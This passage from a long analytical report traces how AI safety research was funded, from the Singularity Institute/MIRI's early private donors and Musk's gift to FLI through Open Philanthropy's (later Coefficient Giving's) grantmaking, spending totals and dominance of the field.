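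The philosophical arguments seem to explain part of the shift. Elsey and Moss report that 46% of respondents in 2022 agreed, and 37% disagreed, that their effect on the distant future is "the most important consideration when it comes to doing good". Agreement with this and three related ideas, such as comfort with low-probability projects, accounted for about 30% of the variation in whether people preferred longtermist causes. Money may explain some of the rest. Commenting on the 2022 results, Devon Fritz argued that longtermism unsurprisingly had many adherents, because most funding for building the community had gone to longtermist work. Moss replied that respected figures in the movement probably had much influence apart from the money.

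Between 2022 and 2024, ratings of AI risk rose while agreement with longtermism fell very slightly. A reader suggested that more people were worrying about AI for the sake of people already alive, which would fit both changes. But Moss and Pedersen pointed out that respondents who rated AI highly also gave far more of their resources to the "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)" category. The category's wording makes this hard to interpret, because someone worried about a catastrophe next year could reasonably choose it too.

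### The charge of a hidden agenda

Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, disputes that the movement changed its mind. For *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023), she analysed 4,836 texts, most of them published online by effective altruists and their organisations. She argues that the movement always told newcomers and the press about the global poor, while its core members cared mainly about AI and existential risk. In her account, phrases such as "doing good" suited both causes and made it easier to lead recruits from one to the other. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* makes the same charge more bluntly.

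Some of her evidence is damaging. In 2011 an anonymous leader of Giving What We Can advised the group that became 80,000 Hours to talk about lives saved "with their public face" and let committed members hear about existential risk. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he valued the rest of effective altruism only for drawing people towards that cause, and in 2015 that existential risk could not be the movement's public face. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, agreed with the focus on the far future but was uneasy to find that the core members' views differed so much from the introductory material. He compared the arrangement, with some exaggeration, to a conspiracy or a church.

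Gleiberman also points out that Beckstead presented himself to the media as a campaigner against poverty while writing about existential risk. But he did not hide his interest in existential risk. In July 2013 he defended his thesis in an interview on MIRI's website, Muehlhauser's *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, which listed his positions at Giving What We Can and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Few people outside the movement would have read it, so the interview is stronger evidence against secrecy than against selective publicity.

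Karnofsky's record is harder to fit into a single plan. He ran the movement's best-known poverty charity, published a long attack on the leading AI risk organisation in 2012, and made AI a major priority only four years later. The poverty work was also real, and MacAskill says Giving What We Can raised hundreds of millions of dollars for causes such as bed nets and deworming. The bluntest remarks about public image came from Yudkowsky and the blogger Scott Alexander, who were influential but did not run Giving What We Can or 80,000 Hours. Gleiberman herself does not doubt that people in the movement sincerely believe they are doing good.

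The evidence for selective marketing, especially before 2017, is much stronger than the evidence for a plan shared by all the leaders. On a related question, Sebo (2024) hypothesises that effective altruism is partly esoteric, in the sense that its followers might do more good by not openly teaching everything they believe. Some organisers came to see selective marketing as a mistake. A 2019 guide for local groups still suggested that poverty and animal welfare were easier subjects to begin with, but warned that newcomers who heard only about those might later feel misled.

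## Individual donors before the foundations

People kept giving to the Singularity Institute after GiveWell refused to recommend it. Private donors paid for most of its work in the fifteen years before August 2016, when Open Philanthropy made its first grant to the institute, by then called MIRI. These donors judged the arguments about AI for themselves, and a few gave so much that the institute's survival depended on them.

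### The Singularity Institute's first backers

The institute began accepting donations in April 2001 and stayed tiny for years. It had about $32,000 at the end of 2004, according to *SIAI* (2011), a LessWrong reader's review of its tax filings. Until 2005 it paid Yudkowsky through research grants, and it said in its filings that no public funds went into those grants.

Peter Thiel's arrival increased the scale of donations. Between December 2005 and February 2006, he matched other people's donations up to $100,000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In a matching drive, a wealthy donor promises a dollar for every dollar that others give, up to a limit. This gives small donors a reason to give before the deadline, but the match doubles the effect of their gifts only if the wealthy donor would otherwise have kept the money. Thiel's drive reached its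 limit, and he joined the institute's board of advisers.

In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000, which together made up most of the institute's donations that year. *SIAI* describes it as a surprise that the institute relied so heavily on a few large donors rather than many small ones. The institute also had less than a year's costs in reserve. Amy Willey, an intern, uncovered the 2009 theft, and the institute made her its chief compliance officer the following month.

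In February 2011 the institute's staff gave Karnofsky rough figures for the previous year. The institute had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000, including $250,000 from Thiel. It cost about $500,000 a year to run. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, and some visiting fellows received only room and board for their work.

The Thiel Foundation's gifts eventually came to $1,627,000, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors*, and they appear to have stopped in 2015. Campos and Schiff describe how Thiel's connection with the institute also led him to invest in DeepMind. Yudkowsky introduced him to the founders of the company, which set out to build the kind of AI the institute feared, and Thiel became its first investor.

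### Jaan Tallinn and the smaller donors

Before donating to the institute, Jaan Tallinn spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for anyone who could refute its ideas, and concluded that nobody could, according to its staff. In December 2010 he and another supporter, Edwin Evans, offered to match up to $125,000 in donations over the next month. Tallinn also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in Massachusetts. Fortune (2020) described him as a prominent donor to Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

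Tallinn's direct gifts to MIRI total $1.63 million, almost exactly the same as Thiel's. His total support was larger, because MIRI received another $4.5 million through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which have distributed his money.

Searching for rebuttals is a reasonable way to test an argument, but a weak one when most experts have never looked at it. In the 2011 conversation, Karnofsky said that he too had seen few decisive rebuttals of the institute's ideas, but that this might be because the people best placed to answer were ignoring them. Tallinn's search also could not settle Karnofsky's doubts about the team. When Karnofsky said that few impressive people endorsed the institute, the staff named Thiel and Tallinn as their two biggest endorsers. Anyone who gave because those two did was relying on the two men's private judgement,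 whereas a foundation would have wanted an evaluation.

Thousands of people gave smaller amounts. MIRI counts 4,813 contributors over its history, and several of the larger donors first learned of MIRI through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. The table lists the individuals who have given most, with gifts from Thiel's foundation counted as his. MIRI's totals for recent donors include matching money that their gifts attracted, so some are a little too high.

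| Donor | Known for | Given to MIRI by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Investing in cryptocurrency | $15.6 million in 2021 alone |
| Vitalik Buterin | Co-founding Ethereum | $5.4 million |
| Jaan Tallinn | Skype | $1.63 million, given directly |
| Peter Thiel | PayPal | $1.63 million |
| Jed McCaleb | Creating the currency system Ripple | $0.77 million |
| Loren Merritt | Writing video compression software | $0.75 million |
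| Edwin Evans | Co-founding the company Linc Global | $0.64 million |

### Elon Musk's $10 million

FLI was less than a year old when it received the largest gift in the field so far. In 2014 it had taken in $201,329 and spent $22,410, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, and volunteers did all its work. In the first days of January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. It also published an open letter calling for research on keeping AI robust and beneficial. Research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it, as did the founders of DeepMind.

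Elon Musk, who had attended the conference, announced a $10 million donation within two weeks. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes him as saying that leading AI researchers were calling safety important and that he agreed with them. He in effect relied on the signatories' judgment of the cause.

FLI distributed the money through a competition open to researchers anywhere in the world. Most of the money was for technical work, and the rest was for fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy (CSER, 2015). Individuals and small teams could apply for project grants, and universities for money to found centres on policy and forecasting. Applicants sent short proposals by 1 March, and AI experts reviewed them. FLI then invited the best applicants to submit full proposals, and a panel chose the winners in late June. FLI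 planned to spend $6 million in this round and keep $4 million for whichever areas later looked most promising.

Open Philanthropy followed the competition closely and described it in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). Its staff read the first proposals with help from Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and later a co-founder of Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would not fund all the good proposals.

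A condition on Musk's gift made the shortage worse. FLI had to spend the money evenly, $2 million a year for three years. One-year projects would draw only on the first year's money, so the panel could run out of it while money for the third year sat unused. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, which made room for shorter projects. It also suggested that some applicants spread their work over a longer period, and many agreed.

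On 1 July FLI announced about $7 million in grants, lasting up to three years, for 37 projects chosen from nearly 300 applicants. Three teams would develop ways for AI systems to learn what people want by watching their behaviour. Others would study how AI systems could explain their decisions, how to keep AI's economic effects beneficial and how to keep people in control of weapons. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI won a grant to study how to align superintelligent systems with human values. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) put the largest award at about $1.5 million. That matches the £1 million that Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) reported for a joint project between Bostrom's institute and CSER.

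The list of winners probably mattered as much to academics as the money, because a computer scientist who wanted to work on AI safety could now point to a competition that leaders of the field had entered. The winners included Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence; Manuela Veloso, one of its past presidents; and Francesca Rossi, president of the field's main international conference. Open Philanthropy considered these the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety. Nate Soares, who took over MIRI that June, later called the Puerto Rico conference the turning point at which top academics began to focus on AI risk.

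FLI advised finalists in the competition that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some researchers thought a grant that small was hardly worth applying for. Several strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected this was partly why few winners worked on deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's leading AI systems.

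The people involved also had close ties. Daniel Dewey, who did much of the work of running the competition, worked at Bostrom's institute, which shared the largest award. Open Philanthropy thought the panel had consistently chosen on quality, but Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision, was Dewey's friend and former colleague.

### Gifts in cryptocurrency

Jed McCaleb gave MIRI $500,000 worth of XRP, the currency of the Ripple system, in January 2014. Gifts of cryptocurrency became much more important in 2017, when prices rose steeply. An anonymous investor gave MIRI $1.01 million in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. MIRI's fundraiser that December raised $2.5 million from more than 300 donors, and the largest gift was $763,970 in ether from Vitalik Buterin.

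A charity usually has to sell donated tokens to pay salaries, and it bears the loss if the price falls first. In 2021 the anonymous investor of 2017 gave MIRI 3,001 MKR, tokens that carry votes in a cryptocurrency project called MakerDAO, which MIRI sold for $15,592,829. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), the donor allowed it to spend at most $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024, with the remaining $5.6 million available in 2025. In May 2021 Buterin unexpectedly gave MIRI 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159.

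Buterin's gift to FLI in 2021 was far larger and much harder to convert to cash. It consisted mainly of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke. Its creators had sent Buterin a huge quantity without being asked. FLI reported $670.5 million in contributions that year, up from less than $500,000 the year before, so nearly all of it must have come from him.

A charity records donated tokens at their market value when it receives them, and reports a loss if it later sells them for less. FLI reported losses on asset sales of $123.6 million in 2021 and $90.0 million in 2022. If all these sales were of Buterin's tokens, the gift produced about $457 million in cash, which is still more than 45 times Musk's donation.

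Most of the money left FLI's accounts. FLI reported $379 million in expenses for 2022, of which about $2 million was pay, and ended that year with net assets of $11.6 million. Much of the spending seems to have gone to related organisations that now support FLI. FLI's *Financial Statements* for 2025 record $45.2 million from the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes FLI's executive director. One donor accounted for 99% of FLI's revenue that year.

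FLI presents this arrangement as a source of independence. Its *Finances* calls Buterin's gift unconditional, says he has no part in FLI's decisions and describes some of the money as an endowment. FLI refuses donations from AI companies, including Musk's SpaceXAI. It spent $46 million in 2025, and refusing those donations would be harder if it had to raise that much every year.

### Conviction in place of evaluation

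Donors who trusted their own judgement could move quickly. FLI had a list of winners less than six months after Musk's announcement. Open Philanthropy named AI risk a priority only in March 2015, when Musk's money was already on offer.

Private donors also let an organisation change direction. The Singularity Institute started developing a programming language in 2001, cancelled it in 2003, and rewrote its official mission in 2007, 2010 and 2013. Its staff told Karnofsky that these changes were one reason it had so few achievements to point to. Few foundations would have kept funding it through them, and Bostrom's institute had to fit some of its early research to its grants.

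The same tolerance could keep poor work going. Open Philanthropy finally gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite "strong reservations" about the technical research it had reviewed. The better argument for the early donors is that they funded an organisation that influenced other people. Timelines credits the Singularity Summit with a key role in interesting Max Tegmark, FLI's president, in AI risk, and Tallinn has named MIRI as a main source of his views on it. Without Thiel's money in 2006, the Summit might not have happened. But nobody was measuring this influence at the time, and donors who gave for the sake of the research were backing work that was unlikely to succeed.

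Their support was also unreliable. FLI received between $2.1 million and $3.3 million in each year from 2015 to 2019, and then only $481,825 in 2020. MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most of its new research private. Its year-end fundraiser brought in $2.5 million in 2017, $951,817 in 2018 and $601,120 in 2019. MIRI said the likely reasons included lower cryptocurrency prices, a change in American tax law and the difficulty of judging research that donors could not read. Some people who had been earning to give had also taken jobs in the field and had less to donate. So many things changed at once that nobody can say how much the secrecy reduced donations. Early in 2020 MIRI expected $600,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and received $300,000.

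The large gifts of 2021 allowed MIRI, for the first time, to operate for years without raising more money. In 2024 it took in $1.53 million and spent $6.51 million, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. It could afford the difference because it still had $16.5 million in assets, enough for about two and a half years at that rate. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists another anonymous Ethereum investor among its 2026 donors, with a gift of at least $500,000.

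## Open Philanthropy: why it took up AI risk and how it spends

The early donors relied on their own reading of the arguments about AI, whereas Open Philanthropy had staff to investigate the subject and most of a Facebook co-founder's fortune to draw on. It began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, a project for causes that could never meet the standard of proof GiveWell set for a malaria charity. Holden Karnofsky, who led it, had twice declined to recommend the Singularity Institute. By September 2016 he was advocating work on AI risk, and he published an explanation of the change.

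### Three changed beliefs

Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had changed his views on how serious AI risk was, how much to trust the ideas of effective altruists, and whether a project needs regular feedback to succeed. He gave the history of each change in a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*.

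Karnofsky first heard about AI risk in 2007. For years, he was influenced most by how few people with relevant expertise endorsed the institute's arguments. He assumed that computer scientists had good counterarguments they weren't bothering to publish, and he thought his own distinction between tools and agents might be one of them.

After GiveWell moved to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked in AI. He gathered that most of their colleagues were uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and had no particular reason for dismissing the risk. He skimmed *Superintelligence* before it was published, thought it made the institute's case more clearly, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that giving AI systems the right values was a real problem. The criticisms Karnofsky read struck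 him as weak, and no AI researcher he read used his argument about tools. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 confirmed the change. He had been influenced by the silence of experts, but concluded that there were none, because no academic field studied the question.

He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. This approach seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, which he had thought unlikely in 2012.

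Karnofsky's low opinion of effective altruists had applied mainly to the people around LessWrong, not to GiveWell's own followers. He thought they drew strange conclusions from short, abstract arguments and had achieved little. He now counted AI risk as something important that they had noticed early. Open Philanthropy's own comparison of causes had meanwhile led it to farm animal welfare and pandemics, which effective altruists already favoured. When he talked to leading staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, they defended probabilities of 1% or 10%, so he stopped suspecting them of Pascal's mugging, which relies on a tiny chance of an enormous outcome. Karnofsky shared a house with Nick Beckstead, by then a colleague, but thought his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part in changing his mind. Open Philanthropy began funding the growth of the effective altruism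 community, with Beckstead in charge.

Karnofsky's change of mind about feedback is the hardest to trace. In 2007 he believed that people seldom achieve much by reasoning alone, and that they need to try things and adjust, or compete with others until the bad ideas drop out. Later he and his colleagues looked through 100 claimed successes of philanthropy, and he found more of them impressive than he had expected. Many of those had relied little on feedback. He was also struck by Bell Labs, which produced great value with little competition or accountability, and by Jeremy Bentham, who used simple logic to argue for the abolition of slavery and equal rights for women. Karnofsky still preferred projects with good feedback, but he no longer ruled out projects without it.

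This historical evidence is the weakest part of his account. People still read about Bentham partly because he was right so often. Karnofsky knew about this selection bias and thought it could not explain everything, but he had not kept good records of his reading. The three changes also reinforced one another. The case for AI risk raised his opinion of effective altruists, which made him readier to trust their arguments about AI, so he may have counted some evidence twice. The reception of *Superintelligence* is better evidence because it surprised him and came from people outside the movement, though it showed only that AI researchers had no ready answer to a question few of them had studied.

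### The decision of 2016

Open Philanthropy listed AI among its priorities in 2015. The following May, Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the organization planned to make AI a major priority that year. He used "transformative AI" to mean AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

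In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was moderately confident in that figure, and highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%. He thought a catastrophic accident was unlikely overall, but would be so damaging that the risk mattered a great deal. Elon Musk had by then turned his attention to OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder as large.

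Karnofsky's main doubt had been whether anyone could do useful work so early, since transformative AI might be more than a century away. He changed his mind for two reasons. Researchers had described problems they could already study, such as how to stop a system from tampering with the sensor that reports its reward. Funding early research would also train people the field would need later, even if the research itself proved useless.

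Open Philanthropy at first invested more senior staff time than money, because few projects were ready for a grant. It asked 35 AI researchers outside its circle to talk, and 25 did. It met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected, but a few of the prominent researchers it thought most likely to be sceptical declined, so the sample probably leaned towards the sympathetic. Karnofsky's reservations included the danger of an echo chamber. At the time he expected AI to do more good than harm, and he also worried that alarming publicity would lead governments to regulate it prematurely, which he thought would probably do harm.

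### Hits and failures

Karnofsky called the decision an example of hits-based giving, which accepts that most grants may fail because a few large successes can justify all the grants together. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares grants by expected value, so it treats a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths as equal to preventing 500 for certain. In 2016 Open Philanthropy was willing to back work that was more than 90% likely to fail.

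Open Philanthropy's favourite precedents are the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which set off the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the research behind the contraceptive pill. A funder that waited for strong evidence or expert agreement would have missed such chances, so Open Philanthropy required neither, and it did not expect to justify every grant fully in writing. It looked for a clear goal, people with a good record, and staff who knew the field well. It also asked how much good a project would do if it fully succeeded and how much harm it could do if misguided.

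Coefficient also lists failures. Its funding for gene drives, a genetic technique for controlling malaria, has advanced the science but not yet saved lives. After COVID-19 it funded campaigns for stronger pandemic preparedness, but most of the proposed government funding never came. It also suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, which gives it a practical reason to prefer the safer of two grants with the same estimated value.

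Coefficient compares its giving to venture capital, where a few companies produce most of the profit. Unlike a venture investor, who eventually learns which companies made money, a funder of AI safety may never know whether a grant averted a catastrophe. Coefficient's investigators record forecasts of a grant's success and check them later. These checks can show whether a group did the work it promised, but not whether the world became safer.

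### Why AI does not get everything

Coefficient Giving divides its money between several sets of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it, a practice called worldview diversification. This avoids a problem with simply maximising expected value, which might lead a funder to give its whole budget to whichever cause had the highest estimated value, and estimates for the far future are very large. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* distinguishes four worldviews: improving health and wellbeing, preventing global catastrophes, speeding up science and technology, and including animals.

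Coefficient argues mainly that these worldviews have no common scale. Reforming factory farms may look far better than buying bed nets if animal suffering matters even a little, but is worthless if it does not matter at all. More data would not settle the question. A second, practical argument applies even if a common scale exists. Returns diminish within each cause, so a funder that put everything into one would miss better projects elsewhere.

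Coefficient concedes that dividing its money among worldviews means it will not do the most good by any single standard. It sets each worldview's share by how credible it finds that worldview, without a formula, so the split between malaria and AI depends on the judgement of its leaders and donors.

### The bar

Within a cause, a grant has to clear "the bar", the lowest expected return that justifies spending the money. Open Philanthropy had to raise its bar for longtermist work in late 2022, when FTX collapsed and the price of Meta shares, a source of Moskovitz's wealth, had fallen. It paused most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism while it decided where to set the new bar.

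Open Philanthropy staff ranked nearly all the grants it had made in the previous 18 months, along with some from funders linked to FTX. They compared grants in pairs, asking which one they would keep if they could make only one. They then sorted the grants into tiers and decided to fund everything at tier 4 or better. They would fund tier 5 grants under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate. About 40% of the money Open Philanthropy had committed in those 18 months would have met the tier 4 standard, and about 70% would have met the tier 5 standard. Its best guess was that 55% would have qualified for funding, so by that estimate nearly half of its recent longtermist spending would have fallen short.

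Open Philanthropy based the cut-off on its budget. It assumed that longtermist work would get 30–50% of all its money, and chose a cut-off that would let spending roughly double before reaching a rate that would use up that capital in about 20 years. Staff had tried several times to calculate how much each dollar reduces the chance of an existential catastrophe, which could in theory have set the cut-off, but they never trusted the results enough to act on them.

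The bar is therefore relative to other grants, and only people who know the grants in tier 4 can apply it. Readers of the announcement asked for the full list, and several grantees offered to have their tiers published. Others feared that outsiders would misread a ranking that staff had compiled quickly.

### From first conversation to renewal

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five stages, though details vary between teams:

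1. An investigator finds a promising person or organisation, has a first conversation and writes a short note for senior colleagues. Coefficient finds most of its grantees this way, but it sometimes invites open applications.
2. If the colleagues agree, the investigator studies the plan, its likely problems and what grants of different sizes would buy. This usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Complex grants take four to six months.
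3. The investigator makes the case to a manager and senior leaders, who usually decide within one or two weeks.
4. Coefficient recommends the grant to whichever body will pay, such as Good Ventures or a charity that runs donor-advised funds. That body makes its own legal checks. More than 99.5% of the grants that pass the third stage have eventually received their money.
5. The investigator checks on progress, often every six months. Before the grant runs out, Coefficient investigates again to decide whether to renew it.

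In 2024 the median wait for payment after approval was 22 days for American nonprofits and individuals, 50 days for American universities and 76 days for universities elsewhere. Most grantees do not have to write formal reports. Some senior staff control small budgets for "discretionary" grants that skip the usual approval. Coefficient once approved a grant three days after receiving the proposal.

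Investigators tend to know many people in their field, so the procedure has to cover friendships. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires each investigator to keep a list of relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that could overlap with their grants, and to update it at least once a year. The legal team decides how to handle each conflict. It may ask the investigator to tell the people approving the grant, bring in an independent reviewer, or take the investigator off the case. Investigators must raise a conflict at the start of an investigation and again at each renewal.

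Coefficient has never tried to exclude friends altogether. Karnofsky argued in 2016 that barring his friends from advising him or seeking grants would exclude some of the people whose opinions he valued most, and that missing one great project could be worse than making many biased decisions. But friendship is most likely to distort a decision when there is little other evidence, which is often the case in hits-based giving. Open Philanthropy stopped publishing its staff's relationships with grantees in August 2017, a few months after disclosing its ties to OpenAI, so outsiders now mostly have to trust its internal checks. Occasionally someone volunteers a connection, as Berger did in his 2025 letter when he mentioned that his wife had joined MATS, a training programme for safety researchers that Coefficient has funded since 2019.

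### One signature

In 2026 Coefficient Giving shortened its grantmaking process for AI and biosecurity. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. In one case, 12 days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute that will draw mathematicians into AI safety.

Coefficient is in a hurry partly because its staff think transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and one team now plans specifically for that possibility. Another reason is that they expect many new donors, and since an organisation needs time to hire and plan, money that arrives now does more than the same amount in two years.

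Karnofsky was much more cautious in 2016, when he wanted plenty of outside advice and reflection before any major grant because well-meant work on AI could easily do harm. Speed makes sense if the time left is short, but the check that Coefficient relaxed was one of its main protections against an investigator's enthusiasm or loyalty. The grants are also larger than before. In 2026, Coefficient made most of the grants above $20 million in the history of its work on catastrophic risks.

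### How much it spends on AI

Coefficient has published totals only for recent years. Other people have compiled their own from its public list of grants.

| Year | Coefficient's total for technical safety, security and field-building | Its figure for technical safety alone | Outside counts of its AI safety grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | – | about $46 million |
| 2024 | $168 million | $46 million | $50–64 million |
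| 2025 | $351 million | $157 million | about $400 million |
| 2026 | over $1 billion (expected) | – | – |

The two $46 million figures match by coincidence. One is an outside count of all AI safety grants in 2023, and the other is Coefficient's own figure for technical research in 2024.

Outside counts miss grants that Coefficient Giving has not published. It leaves some out of its database because publication could endanger the recipient, for example in a sensitive political setting. Others appear late because, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, the communications team drafts a description, the investigator approves it, and the grantee may ask for a delay. For 2024, *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found $28 million in technical safety grants by October, while Berger later gave a figure of $46 million for the whole year. Publication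 delays probably explain some of the gap.

Which grants are counted matters at least as much. Open Philanthropy ran much of its field-building as a separate programme, so a total of only the grants labelled as AI would have excluded that work. For 2025, by contrast, the outside figure of $400 million can exceed Coefficient's narrower total, even though it leaves out unpublished grants. The outside figure includes all the published grants from two of Coefficient's funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general.

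Coefficient's totals also count money when it is committed, so a three-year, $68 million renewal for the research group Epoch AI counts in full towards 2026, though Epoch AI will spend much of it later. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its commitments have grown about sixfold in two years, but the work they pay for will grow more slowly. In March, Berger still thought AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because staff might do better to help start new organisations that could use more money later.

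Estimates of total funding for the field vary just as much. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the main funders gave a total of $111.2 million in 2024. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts philanthropic spending on climate change at $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety and security received in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety and security, at least four times the other estimate.

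### Other donors and a new name

Open Philanthropy could recommend a grant, but Good Ventures did not have to pay for it. When Good Ventures withdrew from some areas in 2024, Open Philanthropy had to find other donors for any work it wanted to continue there. The limits on what Good Ventures would fund had shifted several times by October 2025. Coefficient cites conservative groups that could do useful work on AI policy as an example of what might not suit Good Ventures.

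Moskovitz and Tuna also sat on the boards of Open Philanthropy, the organisation that advised them. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* lists Tuna as chair of both main boards and Moskovitz as a member of both. The couple paid Open Philanthropy's running costs, and Good Ventures had no staff of its own.

In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Berger attributes the change to its growing work with several donors. The money it directed from people other than Moskovitz and Tuna more than doubled that year, and the team that works with donors grew from two people to ten. By then it was advising more than 20 individuals who gave significant amounts to AI safety and security.

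Coefficient tells new donors that it can usually offer them grants two to five times as cost-effective as the least valuable AI safety grants Good Ventures makes. Coefficient has an obvious interest in attracting donors, but the claim is plausible. Other donors can fund any project that Good Ventures declines for reasons other than quality. Many grantees also want no more than half their money to come from a single source, so a dollar from a new donor may allow them to accept another from Good Ventures. The donor's identity also matters in policy work, because a European group is more persuasive with European funding.

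### One funder's field

Critics complain that a single funder manufactured the field of AI safety, or at least steers it. The evidence for 2024 does show that funding was concentrated. The count that puts the field's funding at $111.2 million attributes 57% of it to Open Philanthropy. If we use Coefficient's own figure of $168 million for its spending and leave the other funders' totals unchanged, its share rises to 78%, though those totals may also be too low.

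Open Philanthropy made a small field much bigger, and it made no secret of that aim. In 2016 Karnofsky said that getting more people to work on AI risk was a main goal, and Berger now lists jumpstarting the field among Coefficient's biggest successes. But MIRI, its early donors and Musk's grants all came before Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority.

The charge that Open Philanthropy steers the field is stronger. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found that 68% of the 2024 technical safety funding it counted went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do. That may have been a sensible choice, but when one funder dominates, its preferences and mistakes set much of the field's agenda. Coefficient admits it was slow to see that more capable AI systems had made technical safety research more productive. It was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety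 Tactical Opportunities Fund, had already been funding some of that work.

Depending on one funder is also a risk for the grantees. *Two Coefficient Givings Beat One Twice as Big* proposes testing for this by asking whether another funder could become a grantee's majority funder if the main one withdrew. Across all causes the answer is often no, and some grantees worry about this. People whose salaries depend on one funder also have a reason not to criticise it.

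Coefficient acknowledges most of this in its call for more funders. It describes its share of the field as concentrated, says that others could correct its blind spots, and welcomes independent advisers such as Longview Philanthropy. A funder that wanted to control the field would be unlikely to direct donors to its rivals. But new donors reduce the field's dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune more than its dependence on Coefficient's judgement, because many of them choose their grants with Coefficient's help. Reducing that second dependence would require funders with their own investigators.

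Such investigators are scarce, and for years Open Philanthropy had too few of its own. Its *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* reports about 110 staff across all causes and more than $750 million in annual giving. Yet for a time after November 2022, only one employee worked mainly on funding technical AI safety research. Peter Favaloro, who later made such grants there, agreed that the shortage had held the organization back, but his team looked for missed opportunities and found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to fund.

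Coefficient still says staff time is the main limit on what it can achieve, and Berger planned to hire about 70 people across all causes in 2026. Some of the people it wants to hire could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at an AI company. It does not intend to match those salaries, but it is considering raising its own.

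## Earlier philanthropies that built scientific fields

Open Philanthropy was trying to turn a small group of people worried about AI into a field of research, and it paid historians to study how earlier donors had done similar things. *History of Philanthropy* lists nine case studies that Open Philanthropy commissioned directly, including ones on same-sex marriage and nuclear weapons. In another, Ben Soskis traced the history of the Center for Global Development, a think tank that had long-term backing from a philanthropist. Open Philanthropy noted that similar think tanks without such backing had to bid for short contracts, and some ended up working much like consulting firms.

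The study closest to AI came from Open Philanthropy's own staff. Luke Muehlhauser, who had seen one struggling field from the inside as head of MIRI, read or skimmed more than 50 book-length histories for *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), which covers eight young fields and movements. His main finding was that the obvious methods, such as paying for workshops, fellowships, courses and professorships, often work. But he chose cases partly because good sources existed, and fields that fail early leave few histories, so successful fields are probably over-represented. The study also appeared after Open Philanthropy had made AI a priority, so it could guide how the money was spent but not the decision to spend it.

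Molecular biology belongs beside Muehlhauser's eight cases, though he did not include it. Historians have argued for decades about how much a single foundation contributed to the field, and admirers now recommend it as a model to people with AI fortunes.

### Rockefeller and molecular biology

In the 1920s the Rockefeller philanthropies avoided choosing research projects. Their trustees disliked planning and feared that critics would accuse them of dictating to scientists. According to the historian Robert Kohler's *The Management of Science*, they spent $45 million on the natural and medical sciences between 1913 and 1933, nearly all of it on buildings and endowments. One Rockefeller board gave $16 million to the natural sciences from 1923 to 1929 and put only 1.6% directly into research. By then American universities had outgrown the Rockefeller Foundation's fixed endowment. To keep its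 influence, the foundation had to focus its giving more narrowly.

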